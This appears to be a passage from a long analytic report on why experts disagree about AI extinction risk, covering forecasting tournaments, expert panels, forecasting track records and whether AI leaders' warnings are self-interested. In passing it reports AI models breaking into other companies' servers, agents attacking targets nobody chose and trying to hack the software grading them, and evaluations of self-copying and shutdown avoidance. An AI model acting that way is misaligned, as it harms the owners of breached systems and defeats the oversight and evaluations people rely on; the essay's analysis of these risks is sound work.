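The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI. The concerned experts pointed out that humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out large mammals on most continents after arriving there. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader who commented on the institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a theory, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the past. Another reader thought this was probably right, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that these had failed to persuade people chosen for their record of good predictions. The need to argue against precedent explains why the concerned experts rely on long arguments,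 but it doesn't make those arguments more reliable.

Both groups then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

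There is a mathematical reason for such a small effect. A consistent forecaster expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, because they should already have made any change they can foresee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concerned expert now says 25%. She would move to 30% if METR found those abilities and to 17.5% if it didn't, and she thinks a finding 60% likely:

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 17.5% = 25%

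Suppose a forecaster puts the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and would move to 30% if a certain near-term finding emerged and 17.5% if it didn't. She thinks the finding is 60% likely. A sceptic who agrees with that 60% will expect her estimate to stay at 25% on average, while a sceptic who thinks the finding only 20% likely will expect it to fall to 20% on average. Near-term events can therefore be expected to narrow a dispute about 2100 only if the two sides predict different near-term events, and mostly they don't. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

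*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released December 2025) reached a similar conclusion without bringing anyone together. It used transcripts of 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview programme that has featured many AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately listed each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third reconciled the two lists. The models also filled in unstated premises and labelled every premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a belief about cause and effect, or a value judgement.

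The models then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. For each pair, they looked for the conflicting premises and separated the root conflicts from those that would disappear if another conflict were resolved.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
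| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree that human extinction is unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

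Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and their public reasons may not be the ones that convinced them. The study also used language models to determine what counted as a disagreement, though two human reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196. The result agrees with the institute's, which came from a very different method. If both are right, better evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute, because the two sides want the same outcome.

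### A standing panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts every month. The panel began with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer many of the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey on catastrophic risk held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population (over 800 million people) within a five-year period. They gave one estimate assuming that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming that by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

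| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are far below those of Saeri and colleagues' panel, but that panel counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. When LEAP asked separately about smaller disasters, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently take AI risk in general seriously, and their doubts in the XPT were specifically about extinction.

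LEAP's definition leaves out a permanent loss of human control that kills few people, so its numbers understate catastrophic risk as defined at the start. The survey also closed before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would, so a survey now might give higher figures.

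Nine months of news raised experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI's abilities and narrowed the gap between the two groups more than four months of argument had. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from the spring of 2026 on a scale of technological importance that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average rating expected for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms most professionals at almost all non-physical work. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, superforecasters gave a median date of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

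### Scoring the tournament

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three concerned benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models), and the fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

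| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts' picture of AI depends on how independent the questions are. If the four outcomes were unrelated, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the results would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four outcomes reflect the same rapid progress in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is about 2.5. The right figure is probably much closer to 2.5 than to 65.

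Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters scored almost the same. Experts did worse on climate technology, where they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters said $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. Experts expected more from technology than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, but were closer to the truth only in AI. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but the pattern is consistent with specialists tending to expect more from their own field, whether or not they have special insight into it.

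Individual forecasters in both groups also did worse than two crude rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts did much better than the typical individual, but didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

### The fastest eighteen months

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Todd is a writer who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

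| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Median LEAP expert, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
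| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution in September 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, soon after its survey closed, a new model reached the LiveCodeBench score that experts had forecast for 2030.

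The last row has the largest error. AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, about the equations that describe how fluids flow, 28 years before the researchers' median date. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. LEAP's experts did better in 2025, when they gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

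Some forecasters did well, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had found an online survey through social media or an AI newsletter. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. They slightly overestimated results on a software engineering test and badly underestimated them on a cybersecurity test. They also expected AI companies' revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. According to Todd, forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or national income by now, even though some had underestimated AI's abilities.

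Even the most aggressive public scenario, *AI 2027*, has had a mixed record. Written by a group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, it described AI automating its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace by the start of 2026, and in July they raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but few forecasters publish a figure showing that their bold forecast was too fast. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a yearly rate of about $65 billion.

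A ranking of forecasters over 18 months of unusually fast progress will favour whoever always expects fast progress. Forecasts made that way would have been wrong for most of the history of AI. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any work a man could do within 20 years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within eight years. Todd's comparison shows whose assumptions suited 2025 and 2026, but it is weaker evidence that those people would notice if progress slowed.

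### Who picks the predictions

Company leaders look much worse in collections of individual predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by 4 September 2026 and counted one success. It belonged to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, who had bet another researcher that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The four failures were

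- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them
- Dario Amodei, who predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Sam Altman, who predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Elon Musk, who predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025

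Even if these five predictions were a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. They are not a random sample, because the ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, and cautious forecasts are seldom among them.

Graders also have to decide what a prediction meant. Hinton's claim was about how well machines would read scans, but the ledger's test was whether they had displaced radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States had grown by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024. That is a reasonable test of his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show how well the software reads scans. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce, and two careful graders could disagree about whether some of them had. Musk's date passed without a machine "smarter than any human", and that phrase is too vague for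 anyone to say how late he will turn out to be.

Amodei seems to have been wrong mainly about timing, at least inside the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Scoring predictions as hits or misses hides how far off the dates were. A prediction that AI will do something by a certain date fails if the event comes six months late and succeeds if it comes 28 years early. A ledger of such claims therefore favors people who underestimate AI progress over those who overestimate it. It would count "AI will solve a Millennium problem by 2054" as a success, although that date was much further from the truth than most company leaders' dates have been. This explains most of the apparent conflict between Todd's verdict on the leaders and their results in the ledger.

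Other collections select predictions differently. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) follows three researchers known for expecting rapid change, and no company heads. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that have failed or are still open. It is useful as a history of mistakes, including those of Simon and Minsky, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate because it omits successful predictions. A single grader's list can also change quickly. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had 12 predictions, with one of the open ones "on track". Three weeks later it had 11, with three "on track", although no more predictions had been settled.

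A fairer record would include every dated prediction a person had made, with a probability for each. Forecasters are often scored by the square of the gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gave 60% to an event that didn't happen would score 0.36, and someone who gave it 99% would score 0.98. Company leaders rarely give probabilities, so nobody can tell whether their failed predictions were confident errors or reasonable guesses.

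### From capabilities to catastrophe

People on both sides use these records to draw conclusions about danger. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites Hinton's mistake about radiologists as a reason to doubt the growing fear of AI. Others could argue that because superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, they must also have underestimated its danger. Both arguments assume that people who predict AI's progress poorly also judge its danger poorly.

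It helps to split the risk into two factors:

chance of catastrophe = chance that very capable AI arrives by a given date × chance of catastrophe if it does

This leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI, but it shows where a track record applies. Records of predicting benchmark results and dates are evidence about the first factor, but nobody has a record on the second.

Better evidence on timing can still change the overall risk estimate a good deal. Suppose a reader accepts the LEAP experts' figures for 2100, 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, and ignores the cases in between. If she thinks rapid progress by 2030 is 20% likely, her estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If she decides from the results of 2026 that it is 60% likely, her estimate rises to 6.8%, even though her view of how dangerous capable AI would be hasn't changed. The XPT's superforecasters also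 more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when asked to assume that AGI or something equally transformative would exist by 2070. By their own reasoning, those who now expect AGI by about 2047 should have raised their old estimate.

Agreeing on timing wouldn't be enough to reconcile the two sides, though. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they had been certain of it, their estimate of the risk would have risen only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. That estimate depends much more on their belief that AI far beyond human abilities is centuries away. Rapid progress in mathematics is some evidence against that belief, but it doesn't show whether such an AI would try to harm people, or whether people would stop it.

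It is a matter of judgement how much the experts' better performance on the first factor should increase a reader's trust in them on the second. Giving equal weight to the XPT's two estimates of extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%, produces an average of 1.7%. If none of the experts' advantage on the benchmark questions carries over, the average stays there. If the benchmark results favour the experts by 2.5 to 1 and that advantage carries over in full, the average rises to about 2.3%. Even at 65 to 1 it would reach only 3.0%, because the average can't exceed the experts' own 3%.

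In the most direct test of carry-over, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the events of 2025 as people who expected them later. About three-quarters of that survey's respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, so a worried group can forecast benchmarks well, but this doesn't show whether their worry is justified.

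The correlation of zero is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run forecasting. Most of the 38 questions had little to do with AI, and worried and unworried participants gave similar answers to many short-run questions. Those answers can't show which group has better judgment about 2100. But the finding does mean that nobody can yet cite a record of accurate forecasts as proof that their estimate of the risk is right.

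Forecasters' skill may also fade when they move from benchmark scores, which follow trends they can extend, to extinction, which has no trend. An analysis of about a million settled forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), found that group forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some of the most consequential areas. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but researchers don't yet know how quickly that success declines on less familiar ones.

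*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is the wrong way to express uncertainty about AI risk. For example, if a die has a star on one face, no star on two, and possibly a star on each of the other three, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6. A single figure hides how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which faces have stars. A forecaster who has to act still needs a single number, but the range shows how far new information could move it.

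Some links between capability and danger are easier to check. In a study of biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Anyone can later check whether models have those abilities and, if they do, take 1.5% as the experts' estimate. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey underestimated this kind of progress, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. That result is more relevant to catastrophe than a mathematics score, although it still concerns what a model could help someone do rather than how often anyone will do it.

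The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so if he does, the result will favour the experts' forecasts by 9 to 1. The institute will also learn whether the sceptics or the concerned experts better predicted the AI of 2030, but it says how much to trust the more accurate group's forecasts for 2100 is an open question.

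## What AI company leaders say, and whether self-interest explains it

Readers can't yet check what company leaders say about catastrophe against what happened, as they can with predictions that come with a date. But they can compare each statement with what the leader stood to gain when he made it. If a leader began to warn of disaster only once warnings had become useful to him, those warnings are weak evidence of what he believes. If he gave the same warnings before he had a company, or if people with no company also give them, self-interest explains less.

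### Dario Amodei since 2013

In October 2013 Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford University. He and two other outsiders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and a colleague from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to question its strategy, and MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, and ends up covering the universe with smiling faces. Amodei found such failures implausible. In MIRI's transcript he suggests that many of the AIs that might end the world would first misunderstand it and fail before they could threaten anyone. He did see danger in an AI that planned around how people would react to what it told them.

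He had nothing to sell at the time. He took the danger seriously enough to argue about it at length, but he argued the more hopeful side.

Amodei moved into AI in 2014 and was working on safety at OpenAI by 2017. Alexander quotes an interview from that July in which Amodei feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

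After leaving OpenAI, Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021. By 2026 he was publishing a major warning every few months. *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared that January and ran to 20,000 words, according to Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him writing that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it.

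In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for binding rules. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had wanted only transparency, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He now wanted outside testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He thought AI might later threaten humanity itself and need stricter rules.

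In September he called for slower development. On 30 November he suggested that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

### Sam Altman's changes of tone

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young companies. In a blog post that month, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but much less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that the machine might wipe people out without being evil, while pursuing some other goal, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands.

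In June 2015 Altman told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, also reports that he would have liked the US government to spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety. By June he was helping to set up OpenAI, which launched in December, so he had more of a stake in AI than when he wrote the February post.

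Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A senator read him the sentence from 2015, suggested he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said the industry might do significant harm to the world. He also proposed that a new agency license the most powerful models.

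His tone then changed. In a November 2023 interview, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 essay, he named only one specific drawback of AI, its effect on labour markets. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model.

In September 2026 Altman changed course again, endorsing Amodei's call to slow down within hours of it being made. The two then urged world leaders to act before AI outpaced people's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). In November Altman said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design (EconoTimes, 2026, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*). He and Brockman agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible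 idea", though they differed about the risks and the safeguards. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares its makers' aims, might be beyond human control. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

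Altman could have changed his mind each time for good reasons. The models of 2023 to 2025 mostly did what people asked, and those of 2026 broke into other companies' servers. Politics could also explain some of the changes, because the government was open to regulating AI in 2023 and was not in 2025. But it does not explain his position in 2026, when he asked for limits under a president who called the danger a hoax. Someone who reads his statements from only one of these periods will think his view is steadier than it has been.

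### One sentence and its signatures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, signed it, as did Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They are two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, did not sign.

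The statement gives no probability, date or policy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, because even 1% is high for such an event, and so could someone who put it at 50%. A signature therefore shows that a person considers the danger real, but not how worried they are. Signing also carried little commercial risk for the company heads, because their rivals signed too and no one company's products looked worse than the others'. An open letter two months earlier had asked for a larger sacrifice, a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and none of the three had signed it.

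Hassabis has since spoken more mildly than the other two. He supported the direction of Amodei's September essay, and on 30 November he endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen quote him as looking forward to helping governments "get this balance right".

### Leaders who play the risk down

Heads of several larger technology companies, by contrast, have played down the risk. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta) in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered, "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Later that year Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most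 of the chips used to train large models, told the *New Yorker* that AI worked no differently from microwaves and that he had never worried about it.

All of them had reasons to say so. Nvidia's value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, and any limit on training would reduce demand for its chips. Zuckerberg's motive is better documented. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. This shows that Zuckerberg had thought about how talk of danger would affect his company, though not that he secretly shared Musk's fears.

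LeCun has better credentials than any of these executives. He joined Facebook in 2013 and led its AI research for years. Alexander notes that he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried about the danger. Little of what he has said on the subject predates his financial interest in AI, so the test that helps Amodei is hard to apply to him. He also gives technical reasons for his view, which readers can examine regardless of who pays him.

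A company's interest does not determine what its people say. At Microsoft, Scott signed the extinction statement a few weeks before Nadella said he wasn't worried. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in the week of the November 2026 essays that "there is no path forward without regulation".

### Danger as advertising

Critics have offered four explanations for the warnings. The table shows two of the interests they cite, for leaders with different positions and one scientist who left the industry.

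| Speaker and date | Company profits from AI | Stock-market listing ahead | Warned of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2015 | Not yet founded | No | Yes |
| Zuckerberg, 2016 | Yes | Already listed | No |
| Huang, 2023 | Yes | Already listed | No |
| Hinton, after leaving Google in 2023 | None | No | Yes |
| Altman, September 2026 | Yes | Put off | Yes |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
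| Hassabis, November 2026 | Yes | Already listed | Yes, in milder terms |

The oldest explanation is that warnings about AI's dangers help sell it. A system capable of killing everyone could presumably also do a company's accounts, and newspapers will repeat the claim for free. Serazio called this "a savvy sales pitch" in the title of his essay on the September warnings. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as "a positioning statement". Amodei uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times in that essay. He means it as a threat, but an investor could easily think it describes a product.

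If warning about danger helps sell AI, everyone who sells AI should do it, especially when they need money or customers. Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang had as much to sell as anyone, but they played down the danger. Altman was quietest about extinction between late 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI was raising enormous sums. The content of the warnings also makes them a poor sales pitch. Amodei's September essay describes AI agents that attacked targets nobody had chosen and tried to hack the software that was grading them, and few businesses would want to buy agents that do this.

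A better version of the self-interest explanation is that companies are advertising their caution, and the danger matters only because it makes that caution valuable. Amodei describes something close to this in his November essay. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. His purpose is to shame rivals into copying good practices, but by his own account a reputation for safety also helps Anthropic hire engineers, who are among the scarcest resources an AI company needs. Anthropic therefore has an interest in being seen as cautious, while Nvidia has nothing comparable to gain.

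### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist. She points to military AI in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report by Garance Burke published by ABC News, and says that "these systems are already used to kill people". The report also lists data centres, mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking as subjects that companies would be glad to avoid. An unproven future threat is more comfortable for them to discuss because nobody can yet sue over it or document its harm.

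Altman's and Amodei's warnings are hard to explain as attempts to distract the public from present harms. Altman published his post in February 2015, before there were any such harms to distract from. Amodei's essays mostly do discuss present harms. The September essay gives a real hacking incident as one of its two main reasons for slowing down, and the June essay discusses lost jobs, surveillance and electricity prices at length.

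Shoker's argument is stronger as a claim about emphasis. Amodei dwells on an incident at OpenAI but mentions Anthropic's own in one sentence, among "similar, though less severe" ones across the industry. In June he wrote that AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices, but he also called public hostility to data centres largely an outlet for wider economic worries, which is a convenient opinion for someone who needs data centres. He treats autonomous weapons mainly as a tool that future tyrants might use, whereas Shoker discusses weapons in use now.

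None of this makes the warnings less likely to be true. Public attention is limited, so even a sincere statement about extinction can crowd out other subjects. People estimating catastrophic risk can apply Shoker's argument by checking what a company has done recently, as well as what it warns about.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, considers the whole campaign an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to their own advantage. Responding to Amodei's November proposals, he wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", as VandeHei and Allen report. For example, a requirement that costs $50 million a year (an invented figure) would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and half the revenue of one earning $100 million.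 With fewer competitors, the large company could then charge more.

Of the four explanations, regulatory capture best predicts who disagrees with whom. Sacks notes that the costs of regulation are easiest to bear for a company whose product is a single family of models, and the loudest warnings do come from two such companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia would lose sales if its customers had to slow down. Meta spent years giving away models that anyone could modify, which a licensing system would have made difficult. Capture would produce this split between worried and unworried executives, which the advertising theory has trouble explaining.

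Self-interest explains the record over time less well. Amodei's team was discussing a coalition of laboratories and an international body in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to protect. OpenAI also opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, and Altman argued against government approval of models the next year, although a company seeking regulatory capture should want strict rules whenever it can get them. As for small firms, Amodei's June proposal would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That would spare most of the custom models Sacks worries about, but it would still burden a start-up that wanted to compete at the frontier.

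A speed limit may not benefit the leading company either. If AI now speeds up AI research, the company with the best model has the greatest advantage and loses the most by having to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model. Its rivals could spend the time catching up. But a limit that applies to every company also prevents rivals from overtaking the leader by being reckless.

Karpf makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on dishonesty. He believes Amodei is sincere, though he won't say the same of Altman or Musk. Still, he finds that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, because the government would require rivals to adopt the testing Anthropic already does. He also doubts that evaluators working inside a company would stay independent without a regulator behind them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth as much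 as the employees they work alongside would eventually apply to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001.

The September essay gives Karpf some support. Amodei writes that coordination would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A plan that doesn't put its author at a disadvantage to his rivals is not a statement against interest. But anyone who sincerely thought a race between developers was the problem would also propose rules that bind all of them. A self-interested executive is about as likely to make such a proposal as a sincere one, so it is little evidence of which Amodei is. It is a reason to examine the details of the rules closely, but it has almost no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

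### Warnings before a share sale

Within two weeks in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper calling for a global slowdown, released a new flagship model and filed to go public. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out the timing. In September, Burke used it to explain the warnings in a report for the Associated Press. The experts, analysts and former government evaluators she interviewed thought the companies were seeking public favour before the midterm elections and trying to set the terms of their own supervision. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and asked for a pause, the companies treated his post as a chance to present themselves as the market's careful leaders when they needed capital.

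This is the most careful statement of the self-interest case. It requires only that companies made use of an alarm someone else had raised, not that anyone invented the danger. It also includes replies from Anthropic, which said it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI, which pointed to its recent pause in training. The main weakness is that the evidence about motive comes from outsiders, who inferred it from timing and from what the companies stood to gain.

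If stock market listings explained the warnings, companies that were about to list should have warned most, and they should have stopped once they had sold their shares. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that Altman said in mid-September that going public would be "ill-advised". He kept warning anyway. Hassabis also warned, although his employer, Alphabet, has been listed since 2004. Anthropic listed in November, and after both the elections and the sale were over at the end of that month, Amodei asked for stricter rules than before. He still had a reason to care about the share price, because founders can rarely sell their own shares for some months after a listing. Even so, the theory did not predict these three results.

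Karpf draws a different conclusion from the listing, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". That is a fair comment on Amodei's priorities, though Amodei could answer that a company needs money to stay at the frontier and that he thinks the world is safer with Anthropic there.

A sincere speaker can also choose a profitable moment, so convenient timing makes a warning weaker evidence of belief but not worthless. Suppose that in an ordinary month an executive who believes in the danger has a 20% chance of publishing a major warning, and one who doesn't has a 5% chance. A warning is then four times as likely from a believer, so a listener who saw a 50% chance that the executive believes in the danger should raise it to 80%. Before a share sale, when attention is worth more, the chances of a warning might be 40% and 20%. It is then only twice as likely from a believer,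 and the listener should go from 50% to only 67%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

In October 2026 Alexander called all such theories "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

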